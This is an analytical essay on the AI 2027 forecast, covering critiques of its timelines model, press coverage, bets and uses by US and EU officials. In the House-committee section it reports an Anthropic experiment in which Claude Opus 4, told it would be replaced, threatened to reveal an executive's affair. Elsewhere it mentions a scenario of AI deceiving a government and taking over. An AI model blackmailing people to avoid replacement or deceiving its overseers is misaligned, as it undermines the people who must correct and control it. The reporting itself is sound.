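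Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI would also take longer to complete its first doubling, and the whole curve would shift to a later date. This answers the nanosecond test well, and it also means that the curve depends almost entirely on the pace of doubling in early 2025 and the guess about how fast that pace will change.

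The supplement had offered several reasons to expect acceleration. One was that horizons had recently been doubling faster. titotal replied that this could be a one-off gain or a new steady pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that it was weak evidence. Another was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make past progress look faster than it was, so any effect it had would be evidence against acceleration. The authors withdrew the argument.

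They defended a third reason, that long projects draw on a common set of skills. Someone who can plan a one-year project, divide it up and correct mistakes along the way needs few new skills for a two-year project. titotal doubted that this applied to language models, which learn from examples, because people have written many more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. A beginner can often get through a week's work by following instructions, but a year's work takes experience.

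By December the authors relied most on an argument from METR's paper. If an AI can complete every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 80%, its 80% horizon is infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever built, the trend must at some point become faster than exponential. titotal had objected that even a thousand-year horizon would describe an extraordinarily powerful system. The authors had the stronger argument, because the measure compares AI with people, so an infinite horizon requires only that AI match people at tasks of every length.

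But the date depends on when the acceleration begins and how strong it is, and their argument establishes neither. Lifland later estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his answers implied for the model. His answers implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last for tasks that take hours to weeks, and about 30% easier for tasks that take weeks to years. He concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons, where AI was in 2025. At 7%, the limit would be 64 months instead of 45. Even so, he and Kokotajlo thought they should have given acceleration more than a 45% chance.

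titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the past almost equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Extending METR's plain long-run trend gave a superhuman coder in 2031 by Jurkovic's standard and in 2035 by Lifland's. A curve that levelled off at ten hours never got there. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this demonstration and wrote that it would have suited their own blog. They took it as a reason to publish more scenarios, while titotal took it as a reason to distrust any one of them.

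### An unused benchmark and a bug

titotal found that the curve through the RE-Bench scores had no direct effect on the second method. The forecasters typed in their own dates for when AI would master the benchmark, and the code ignored the curve. The curve also needed a guess about the highest possible score. Lifland and Jurkovic had put it at about 2, well above what they expected of the best person. They reported that changing this guess made little difference, but they had tried only values that AI would have to exceed the best human score to reach.

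Lifland and Kokotajlo defended adjusting a trend by judgement, and noted that the write-up had listed the adjusted dates. They largely conceded the more important criticism, that the RE-Bench step served no purpose. It was partly left over from a version of the model that predated METR's chart, and they had been short of time. They also agreed that the method wrongly shortened the doubling time when AI mastered the benchmark, even in runs meant to keep it constant.

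The most consequential mistake was a bug that overstated how much AI speeds up research. titotal ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI had made progress about two-thirds faster since 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was 3% to 30%. Lifland had meant AI to make algorithmic progress 1.87 times as fast as normal at the halfway point to the superhuman coder, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Fixing the bug made his median date from the first method nine months later. The corrected accelerating curve also matched METR's past data better, though the authors said this was partly luck.

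### The graph and the look of rigour

The AI 2027 website showed a rising curve of time horizons in a box in its March 2027 chapter, with METR's results marked along it. Alexander and Kokotajlo later posted versions with new models' scores added and presented them as early support for the forecast. titotal discovered that the curve had not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. The original graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest models in METR's results.

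The authors apologised and corrected the graph. They explained that Lifland had meant to replace the curve with a real run of the model before publication but ran out of time. They later found that a coding error had also given the curve the wrong shape. In their defence, they pointed out that a typical run of the model had lower horizons in 2025 than the published curve, so using one would have made the new scores look like even stronger support.

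That is probably right about those scores, but the mistake still mattered because a reader who saw new results fall on the curve would have wrongly thought that the forecast had passed a test. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged that they had drawn the curve partly so that it would reach a superhuman coder at roughly the right time for the story.

titotal suspected that the combination of a gripping story and "seemingly-rigorous research" had made people take the date seriously. Some were making life decisions on the strength of it, titotal wrote, although the model had neither a strong theory behind it nor a good match with past data. The authors replied that they had described the scenario only as "informed by" trends and other evidence, and that the story had gone viral but the model had not. That last point doesn't help them much, because a reader can be impressed by 24 pages of modelling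 without opening them. In December they added a disclaimer to the supplement, which now states that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

The forecasters had a stronger answer to the complaint about life decisions. Someone considering law school has to pay now for benefits spread over a whole career, and AGI could wipe out much of them. Even a person who ignores the question is assuming that AGI is far away, while avoiding all long commitments assumes that it may be close. titotal recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and declined to offer another model. Lifland replied that this advice is hard to follow without some probabilities, because the right plans would differ if AGI were equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years or had a substantial chance of arriving in the next five.

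### Lifland's corrections

Lifland had begun to revise the model before titotal's article appeared, after criticism from another reader, Peter Johnson. The most important change was to better account for diminishing returns, the tendency of each software advance to need more research than the last. The revised version, dated 7 May, also made acceleration more likely at longer horizons. These changes moved his median in the first method from August 2027 to February 2029, and in the second from December 2028 to March 2030.

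The new version did not appear on the website until June, by which time titotal had written most of the critique. titotal thought the new version was better in some ways but objected that Lifland had added many equations without explaining them. In their first reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo said titotal's criticisms would not move their overall median significantly. Lifland later amended this to say they might. The authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each under a scheme that rewarded people for finding mistakes.

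| First method, with Lifland's inputs | Median for a superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| April 2025, as published | August 2027 |
| May 2025 revision | February 2029 |
| With the research speed-up bug also fixed | November 2029 |

In July 2025 Lifland moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. He cited the corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down ("downlift"). His forecast moved by about as much as the model's output had, so the allowance he had made in April for undiscovered mistakes was evidently too small.

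### How much of the date came from the model

The model had changed both men's forecasts before publication, but their beliefs also influenced the model. Lifland said he had tried not to tune the inputs to fit his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent, and he accepted that the number of free choices was a reason to distrust the result. One commenter suggested treating the exercise as a check that the authors' views did not contradict known trends. That is a good description, but the check was easy to pass, since titotal had found reasonable-looking curves for almost any date.

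The model gave better support for taking 2027 seriously as a possibility than for choosing it as the forecast date. In the first method, the corrections cut the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland estimated that someone who ruled out the accelerating curve but accepted his other choices would still put the chance above 10%. A 10% chance of something this important would justify a good deal of preparation. But the difference between 10% and 55% came from a bug, the treatment of diminishing returns and a belief about how quickly long tasks become easier. METR's measurements could not settle any of these, and METR's own trend pointed to the 2030s.

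## Press, podcasts and video, April to August 2025

Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks. Their interview with Dwarkesh Patel, who had talked to Aschenbrenner a year earlier, drew 166,000 views over the same period, and its YouTube page later showed 333,200. Members of the team gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. Kokotajlo also appeared on shows with very different audiences, including the New York Times podcast Hard Fork and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's programme.

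Floyd's film *We're not ready for superintelligence* (2025) reached far more people. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, released it on 9 July on its new YouTube channel, AI in Context. The organisation wrote in its announcement, *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), that it was time for the broader public to join the conversation about fast AI progress. Messinger's *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025) reported that the film had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of viewing by 24 December. That is roughly nine and a half minutes per view. Messinger and Floyd's *New Video* (2026) put the view count above 10 million by March 2026.

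### How the coverage dated the story

Kevin Roose interviewed Kokotajlo and Lifland for the New York Times before the launch, and The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reprints his report. Kokotajlo told him that AI would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". On a whiteboard, he dated the superhuman coder to early 2027 and the superhuman AI researcher to mid-2027, if trends held. Roose wrote that the authors expected AI to surpass human intelligence within two to three years, which would be as late as spring 2028. Roose gave no median, although Kokotajlo recalls telling a reporter from the paper why he had moved his to 2028. The article's only percentage is Kokotajlo's 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

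Kokotajlo had used a firm tone before Roose did, introducing the date with "we predict". On Patel's podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, he described the scenario as "sort of like our median guess". But he and his colleagues had written in a version of the scenario's first footnote that it depicted "something like our mode" and that their median was somewhat later. On the podcast he may have meant the pace of events, which the team did regard as roughly its median, but a listener could not have known that.

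Alexander suggested that Patel think of the team's timelines as 2070 or 2100, with the last 50 to 70 years of progress compressed into 2027 and 2028. On this view, the forecast depends almost entirely on the intelligence explosion, and someone who doubts the explosion has no reason to accept a date near 2027.

In May the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination" (transcript in Douthat, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025). Within minutes Kokotajlo said his current guess was "more like 2028 instead of 2027, actually". Douthat joked about the extra year of civilisation, and they returned to the story's dates. The next day the same newspaper ran an article headed "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon". UCSF Neuro AI Lab's *Radically unpredictable times* (2025)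 set the two headlines side by side. Neither headline includes odds, so a reader of both would learn that people disagreed but not by how much.

Other outlets linked the year to the catastrophe. In the story, the AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. The Week's headline, *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*, moved the disaster three years earlier. Two other retellings kept 2027 but moved the extinction later. BBC World Service's *AI2027* (2025), an eight-minute film from 1 August, moved it about five years, to the mid-2030s. The BBC's description of the film has AI going rogue in 2027 and humanity dying out within a decade. Three days later, Kanchwala (2025), in *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?*, gave the extinction date as 2037, apparently by adding the BBC's decade to 2027.

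The table compares this coverage with the post in which Alexander announced the scenario to his own readers.

| Treatment | Headline or title | How it presented 2027 | Later date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, April | "Introducing AI 2027", subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" | Kokotajlo's mode | Medians from 2028 to the early 2030s; an "80th percentile fast scenario" |
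| The Star, from the New York Times, April | "This AI forecast predicts storms ahead" | A plain prediction | "Two to three years"; no odds for the date |
| Patel, April | "2027 Intelligence Explosion" | "Sort of like our median guess" | Superintelligence potentially in 2028 |
| Douthat, May | "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination" | A best guess with a lot of uncertainty | "More like 2028"; no odds |
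| BBC World Service, August | "Is this how AI might destroy humanity?" | A plain prediction | Mid-2030s, for extinction |
| Kanchwala, August | "Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?" | A plain prediction | 2037, for extinction |

Only Alexander, a co-author, gave readers the mode, the later medians and a rough probability together. He also wrote that he hoped to make "our 3-5 year timeline" feel plausible, which from April 2025 means 2028 to 2030. Kokotajlo volunteered a later date to Douthat's audience. The BBC retold the plot, where a median does not fit naturally. Floyd's film leaves the year out of its title, but when Kokotajlo later appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host introduced the scenario as a path to "AGI by 2027 and AI takeover by 2030".

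These examples show what prominent English-language outlets offered their audiences, but not what anyone came to believe. Nobody appears to have published a survey or experiment on how reading AI 2027, or watching a film about it, changes people's expectations. View counts are a poor substitute because they include people who gave up after a minute and people who already agreed. One reader told the authors that he had shared the scenario widely because it matched what he had thought for two years. He added, "Not everything will happen that fast, sure", so he had apparently discounted the date on his own.

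AI 2027 predicted that the wider public would not become very worried about AI, with only 4% of Americans naming it as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 polling. Part of the reasoning was that the poll is hard to move, since climate change had just scored 1%.

### Objections to the date

BBC World Service lists Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, as the critic in its film. In the film he called the scenario "not impossible, but extremely unlikely to happen soon". He thought its vividness was good for making people think, and hoped it would push them towards better regulation and international treaties. But he gave no probability or date. The authors also thought 2027 would probably pass without AGI, so it's hard to tell how much Marcus disagreed with them.

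The BBC's narrator added two complaints from other critics. The first was that the scenario does not explain how the AI agents make such large leaps. That is unfair, because the authors published a supplement estimating the length of each step, though the estimates are open to doubt. The second was a comparison with driverless cars, which people had expected to fill the streets ten years earlier and which now operate in only some cities. This objection is better, because a car that drives well most of the time still needs a driver.

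Philip, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, made a similar argument about AI research. He expected AI to reach superhuman scores on every public benchmark by 2027 or 2028, but he questioned what those scores would mean. The timelines model uses an 80% success rate, which he thought "shockingly unreliable" for a system that works without supervision. He also expected specialist companies to guard data that an AI would need to become superhuman in their fields. Lifland replied that the model includes an allowance for the gap between benchmarks and real work. Philip answered that it ignored two of his four concerns. Philip had the stronger argument, because the allowance was mostly guesswork.

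Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, thought President Trump's tariffs might delay the timetable by raising the cost of an advanced data centre by 15% to 17%. Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted the estimate but pointed out that the computation used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. Growth at that rate would offset a 17% rise in cost in about six weeks. They conceded that a full recession might matter more.

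### Objections to the explosion

Many of the more detailed critics were concerned with whether an intelligence explosion could happen at all, more than with when it would start. Roose believed that powerful AI was coming soon, but he wasn't convinced that superhuman coders would automatically acquire the other skills needed for general intelligence. Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, offered no date of his own but told Roose that the forecast did not seem "grounded in scientific evidence".

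Steve Newman applied Amdahl's law to AI 2027. The law, from computer engineering, describes how the slow parts of a process limit the speed of the whole. AI 2027 had estimated that reaching superintelligence would take people about a hundred years without AI help, and that AI would shorten this to about one. If AI did 99% of the work instantly but the last 1% still went at human speed, the whole would take a year. If 5% stayed at human speed, it would take five. Newman expected at least one such bottleneck.

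The authors endorsed Ryan Greenblatt's answer. He argued that once an AI is better than the best human researchers at everything, no research task is left that only people can do. The computing power needed for experiments could still hold it back, but Greenblatt thought superhuman research taste might make a fixed amount of computing power more than a hundred times as useful. He reasoned that the best employee at an AI company is probably ten times better at using it than a typical one, and extrapolated from that gap to superhuman AI. This answers the general form of Newman's objection, but the tenfold gap is a guess, and nobody has observed what happens beyond the best human.

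Patel raised the same doubt by pointing to how AI companies staff their research. Friends at the companies had told him that only 20 to 30 people worked on the core of pretraining. He asked why Google hadn't moved all its smartest people onto the problem if more researchers would greatly speed up progress. Kokotajlo agreed that adding researchers brings rapidly diminishing returns and said the forecast already assumed this. He expected most of the gains to come from AI systems that would think much faster than human researchers and choose better experiments.

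Patel and Douthat were both more sceptical about what would happen outside the data centre. Douthat expected five to ten years to pass between the design of a robot plumber and the factories to build it in large numbers, because factories need land and supply chains. Patel guessed that if superintelligence existed in early 2028, a robot economy could run without people by 2040. AI 2027 estimated that this would take about a year. The estimate was based on American car plants in the Second World War, which took about three years to start producing a bomber an hour, and assumed that superintelligence could do a similar conversion three times faster. Kokotajlo told Douthat that even five years would not help much if the AI spent them deceiving a government that trusted it. That is a reasonable point about the danger, but it doesn't support the one-year estimate.

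### A different picture of the technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, rejected the framework altogether. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will change society over decades, as earlier technologies did. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish writes that they reject both the idea of superintelligence and the worry that AI systems will help shape their own future. They advise governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient to harm. They disagreed about what kind of thing AI is, so moving the story to 2035 would not have satisfied them.

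The two pictures conflict less over 2027 than they seem to. An AI company could automate its own research while most offices carried on as before, and the scenario has much of the intelligence explosion take place out of public view. Its authors made this point in response to Anton Leicht, who thought that the spread of AI would slow its development by provoking a public backlash and diverting computing power to customers. They argued that the decisive work would happen before wide deployment, and that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for the year it took. Leicht had foreseen this reply and doubted that companies could raise ever larger sums without successful products. The pictures clearly conflict in 2028 and 2029, when the scenario has robots building factories and most of the economy running without people.

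### Objections to the genre

Roose worried that dramatised predictions can turn into apocalyptic fantasy and that a writer looking for drama will overlook dull outcomes, such as AI that mostly behaves well. Alexander told Patel that the median outcome for a forecast like AI 2027 was "being totally humiliated" when events went a completely different way.

The writer Yitzi answered with another story, in which a stock-market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues welcomed it and wrote that such shocks, each unlikely but hard to avoid altogether, partly explained why their median was later than their mode. The explanation was clear, but it appeared on the project's blog several weeks after the launch, when the headlines had already been published.

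### The bets

The AI 2027 team also invited sceptics to bet against them, and confirmed two bets within a few weeks. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Guillermo Rauch will judge the result. The deadline is a year later than the date in the title, but the bet was still attractive only to the team members with the shortest timelines. Lifland should have expected to lose, since his median for the superhuman coder was 2030.

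Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post, "What 2026 Looks Like". Kulveit will pay $800 if AI 2027 has proved at least as accurate by April 2028, and otherwise the authors will pay him $100. The judges will come from a list that includes Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the three best AI systems at the time.

The 8 to 1 odds are a sign of Kulveit's great confidence. He breaks even only if he is right 89% of the time, while the other side breaks even if the scenario matches the older post just 11% of the time. The member of the AI Futures Project team who reported the bet still objected to the odds, writing "I hate to disagree with Daniel", calling them "criminal" and complaining that the team was "basically giving money away to Jan". Taken literally, this means the team member gave the scenario less than a one-in-nine chance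 of being as accurate as its predecessor.

The comparison covers far more than the date, so a low chance of winning doesn't imply an equally low chance of AGI in 2027. The sums are also too small to be good evidence of anyone's beliefs, and $100 may be of little use to a winner who expects superintelligence to follow. Most of the other offers were essentially bets on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. The authors said they could take that bet only so many times before it became boring, and asked instead for bets on what would follow if one did happen then.

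## How officials and legislators used AI 2027, from May 2025

US Vice President JD Vance was Ross Douthat's next podcast guest after Kokotajlo. They spoke in May 2025 and spent a few minutes near the end on AI. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," Vance said in Douthat's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), adding that he hadn't listened to the podcast. He didn't name the paper, and neither man mentioned the year 2027.

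The paper was almost certainly *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo had gone on the show to talk about it. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said Vance "appeared to reference" the scenario. Six months later, Axios' *First look* stated as fact that he had read it. Axios' claim seems justified, although the only evidence is one remark, and Vance didn't say whether he had read both endings or any of the footnotes about later dates.

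### What Vance took from it

Douthat had asked how likely it was that AI would transform the economy while Vance was in office. Vance answered that people in the 1970s had predicted the cash machine would put bank tellers out of work, but that there were now more tellers than when it arrived, doing slightly different jobs. He expected AI to help truck drivers in a similar way, by giving them better hours and a little more sleep. Douthat remarked that this was slow change compared with current predictions, and Vance agreed.

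Vance still expected gradual change after reading AI 2027, in which AI surpasses people at everything by December 2027. The cash machine is a poor argument against that scenario, because it took over only part of a teller's job, while AI 2027 describes machines that can do all of any job. But his answer is good evidence that he hadn't adopted the scenario's date.

His worries were mostly about life outside work. He thought teenagers might come to prefer chatbots to real people, because the chatbots are designed to hold their attention and real people have wants and needs of their own. The closest he came to giving a date was saying that the world could "very soon" have no cybersecurity, leaving nobody's bank account safe.

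Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

A committee in AI 2027 faces the same decision, and its members also fear losing to China. But Vance's answer assumes that the winning country will control the AI. In the scenario's race ending, neither government controls it, so an American victory would not help. Douthat didn't ask Vance whether he found this part of the story plausible, and Vance didn't say.

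American politicians were worried about losing a technological race to China long before April 2025, so I doubt the interview shows that AI 2027 backfired by making Vance more afraid of China than of AI. His answer could also be seen as encouraging, because a vice president discussed a pause and did not rule it out. We can't confirm either reading without knowing what Vance would have said if he had not read the paper.

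Vance finished by saying that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on the scale that AI would require, but that the Catholic Church was. He prayed that Pope Leo would take up the task. By May 2026 Leo had published an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*. OSV News reported that Vance had read "bits and pieces" of it and thought they sounded "very profound". Moral guidance may help people respond to AI, but it doesn't settle whether a government should stop a dangerous project while a rival continues.

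None of this connects the scenario to a decision. Vance also discussed AI on Glenn Beck's radio show, where he stressed the need to keep America's lead over China, a theme Blaze Media used for its headline, *'Full pedal to the metal'*. The White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan later criticised the scenario's title, which shows that an official could also use the date as a reason to discount the warning.

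In July 2026 Axios wrote that the Trump administration had only just come around to the idea of AI safety, but it did not credit AI 2027 with the change. Kokotajlo, who was then promoting a plan to slow AI development, told Axios that it was still worth recommending a good policy to an audience that was "probably not going to listen".

### The House committee on China

Five weeks after the Vance interview, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent 100 minutes discussing many of the scenario's themes. Nobody named AI 2027, according to the hearing's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The hearing was about competition with China, but Peter Wildeford called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*.

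The witnesses were Jack Clark of Anthropic, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network and Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank. The table sorts the main statements about advanced AI by their use and by the grounds each speaker gave.

| Speaker | Use | Statement | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, witness | The date | Someone could build powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 | Anthropic's expectations |
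| Ritchie Torres, Democrat | The race | The first country to reach superintelligence will probably be this century's superpower | The race for the atomic bomb |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi, Democrat | Loss of control, and the race | Nobody should release AGI before knowing it is safe | A clip from *The Matrix*, and a report that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted a bunker |
| Jill Tokuda, Democrat | Loss of control | Any country, including the United States, might lose control of its AI | Beall's testimony |
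| Nathaniel Moran, Republican | Automated research | AI will soon do its own research and development | "My understanding" |
| Beall, witness | Preparation | The government needs secret tests for dangerous abilities, and perhaps limited talks with China | Warnings from leading scientists and AI developers |

Moran came closest to the argument of AI 2027. He asked how the United States could use automated AI research while preventing Chinese systems from acquiring the same ability. Clark replied that nobody would want an AI to design its own successor if it occasionally tried blackmail. Beall called an AI able to build its successors "the very clear red line in which the danger starts".

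Moran had asked for a line that America could not allow China to cross, but the danger Beall described would be just as serious if it arose in an American laboratory. Moran said he absolutely agreed, then repeated that the United States had to win the race. Though they agreed on the term "red line", the two men may have had different ideas about whom it should stop.

This exchange could easily have happened without AI 2027. Clark was referring to an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model received emails implying that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, it threatened to reveal the affair. Several members asked about this and similar experiments, which were recent and easy to understand, and which a witness in the room could describe. Aschenbrenner had also centred his argument on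 automated research a year earlier.

If AI 2027 affected the hearing, it may have done so indirectly. Beall told the committee that nobody knew when AGI would arrive, but that a "San Francisco consensus" expected very advanced AI sooner than anyone was ready for. AI 2027 was one of the best-known expressions of that view. A witness could plausibly have picked up the view from colleagues who had read the scenario and repeated it without citing the source, but the transcript contains no evidence that this happened.

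### Clark's date in the hearing

The date Clark gave was Anthropic's forecast, which the company had sent to the White House before AI 2027 appeared. His wording became firmer as the hearing went on. In his opening statement, he said powerful AI "could be buildable" by late 2026 or early 2027. He later told Darin LaHood, a Republican, that extremely powerful systems "are going to be built in the coming 18 months or so". By the end, he summarised his testimony as saying that powerful AI "arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027".

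In between, Clark told the Democrat Seth Moulton that very powerful systems would arrive in "single-digit years", which could mean as late as 2034. No member asked Clark how likely he thought any of these dates was. Mahnken warned in general terms that the course of AI was difficult or impossible to predict, but he didn't challenge Clark's forecast.

It is also unclear what would count as powerful AI. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) defined it as "a major advancement beyond today's capabilities" and compared it to a country of geniuses in a data centre. Ordinary progress might satisfy that definition, but the comparison implies something extraordinary. Anthropic's submission to the White House had listed four much more specific properties. A legislator who heard only the testimony would have trouble telling in 2027 whether the forecast had come true.

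Members of Congress related the date to a pending decision. Congress was debating whether to ban states from regulating AI, and Clark cited the short time available as a reason for a national framework. If Congress couldn't agree on one, he wanted the states to remain free to act. Moulton hoped this would influence his colleagues' votes on a bill at the end of the week. Someone could oppose the ban for many reasons besides the date, though, and Moulton himself compared AI to social media, which Congress had failed to regulate for twenty years.

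Clark's recommendations were surprisingly relaxed given his timetable. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked whether outside experts should have to verify certain high-risk systems. Clark thought it was too early to decide because government and industry first needed to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. That would leave Congress roughly half a year to pass a law before powerful AI arrived, if his forecast was right. On jobs, he recommended that AI companies start by sharing more data. He told Tokuda that the country should be ready to discuss AI's wider effects on society in "3 or 4 years or so", at least a year and a half after his forecast date.

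He may have expected the technology to arrive quickly and change society slowly. That position is coherent, but the longer the first powerful system takes to affect society, the less it matters to a legislator whether the system arrives in 2027 or 2029, except for the dangers that arise inside the laboratory.

Not everyone who was alarmed by those dangers favoured caution. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, and concluded that America had to win. He asked whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Mahnken said it absolutely would, and suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation. Clark disagreed, arguing that seat belts and airbags had helped carmakers sell more cars. His comparison is weaker for an AI system that a company uses secretly to do research, as OpenBrain does in the scenario,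 because customers can't see that the system is dangerous and choose a safer one.

The bills that members discussed did not originate with AI 2027. After an investigation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, Krishnamoorthi and the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced one of them that day to keep Chinese and Russian AI models out of the federal government. Moolenaar's bill to track advanced chips was a response to smuggling.

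Krishnamoorthi was also working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to follow human values and the laws that apply to people. This proposal has the most in common with AI 2027, but he gave no date for AGI and did not cite the scenario. Requiring good values helps only if somebody can test for them, which his proposal takes for granted. In the scenario, OpenBrain wants Agent-4 to follow the company's values but has trouble finding out whether it does.

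### Von der Leyen and "next year"

The day before Douthat released his interview with Vance, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gave a date even earlier than Clark's. Speaking in Brussels about the European Union's next long-term budget, she recalled that when governments negotiated the current one, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". Then she said, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

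Von der Leyen used the date to argue for a more flexible budget. The current one runs from 2021 to 2027, and governments had committed 90% of its €1.2 trillion in advance. She said it was "simply impossible" to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*. She also gave storms, floods and heatwaves as reasons to be able to move money quickly.

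Her argument didn't depend on the new date being right. If the Commission's expectations about AI had moved by almost a quarter of a century in about five years, that was a good reason not to fix spending seven years ahead. She expressed uncertainty about where technology would lead in the 2030s, but not about 2026. The Lifeboat Foundation's headline then changed "approach human reasoning" to "human-level AI", a much stronger claim.

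The apparent change from 2050 to 2026 may also have come partly from a change of sources. The academics surveyed in 2023 still did not expect machines to outperform people until the 2040s, while company heads were giving dates in the 2020s. Someone who took the first date from academics and the second from company heads would report a large change even if neither group had changed its view.

### The letter from the scientists

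Scientists who objected to the statement wanted to know what it was based on. In an open letter of 10 November 2025, which peberanek (2025) reprints in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, they wrote that the Commission had disclosed von der Leyen's sources after a lengthy process. These were statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The letter doesn't list AI 2027 among them, so it is wrong to count her statement as an example of the scenario's influence, even though she made it seven weeks after the scenario was published.

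The Irish Council for Civil Liberties published the letter with 73 signatures, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later it had more than 200, according to Shrishak and Birhane's *AI Hype is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025). The signatories called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported that they asked von der Leyen to withdraw her own statement, examine the companies' marketing carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence.

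Their criticism of von der Leyen's sources is strong. All three men run companies that benefit when governments expect rapid progress, and the Commission regulates the products that two of them sell directly to the public. The National (2025) reported the council's warning that relying on such people could weaken the Commission's ability to regulate the industry and help inflate a speculative bubble. Amodei had also been more careful than von der Leyen, since his 2024 essay gave 2026 only as the earliest date for powerful AI.

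The signatories also complained that the executives' statements lacked "empirical evidence and formal proof". No forecast of a new technology can be formally proved, and the earlier expectation of 2050 hadn't been either. People with a financial interest are sometimes right, and the heads of AI companies know about systems that outsiders haven't seen. The signatories could have tested the executives' dates better by comparing them with those of forecasters who publish their reasoning.

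Even AI 2027, the best-known scenario of rapid progress, did not support von der Leyen's general claim about human reasoning in 2026. In the story, OpenBrain's best system is still bad at long tasks at the end of that year, and the authors' own median forecasts for AGI were later than the story's dates. If von der Leyen had consulted it, she would have found reasons to be more cautious.

Her statement is hard to check now that 2026 has come, because its wording lets one argue either that AI has approached human reasoning or that it hasn't. AI models can now solve nearly all of the original ARC puzzles, but they still can't be trusted with many long projects. A Commission spokesperson reportedly defended the remark as planning for rapid development, not a firm prediction, but the source is *Ursula von der Leyen on Artificial Intelligence*, an unsigned web summary that deserves little weight.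 The explanation fits the purpose of her speech better than it fits the words "we expect".

Shrishak and Birhane argue that such expectations have also entered European policy. They cite the AI Continent plan, in which the European Commission expects the next generation of AI models to bring a leap in capabilities. The passage they quote shows that the Commission was planning for fast progress, but it does not give 2027 as a date or show that AI 2027 was the source. The Commission published the plan in April 2025, less than a week after AI 2027 came out.

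Some people in Brussels doubted that dramatic timelines were much use to governments. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher there, told the Irish Examiner that having a superintelligent computer for military work would not mean officials could fit it into twenty years of strategic documents. This is a good reason to expect governments to adopt AI slowly, but a weaker objection to the date in AI 2027, because OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, can automate its research without waiting for a ministry to revise its plans.

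## Later estimates and reports of a delay, August 2025 to January 2026

While officials in Washington and Brussels were citing dates in 2026 and 2027, Kokotajlo and his AI 2027 co-authors were moving theirs later. In January 2026, newspapers in several countries reported that Kokotajlo's date had slipped from 2027 to 2034, but his median estimate for AGI had moved by only about two and a half years, mostly in August 2025.

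### How the two medians moved

The AI Futures Project listed both men's estimates when it responded to the newspapers that month. In the list, AGI means a TED-AI, an AI that matches top human experts.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July 2025 | | 2033 | Corrections to the old model, and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers |
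| August 2025 | End of 2029 | | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
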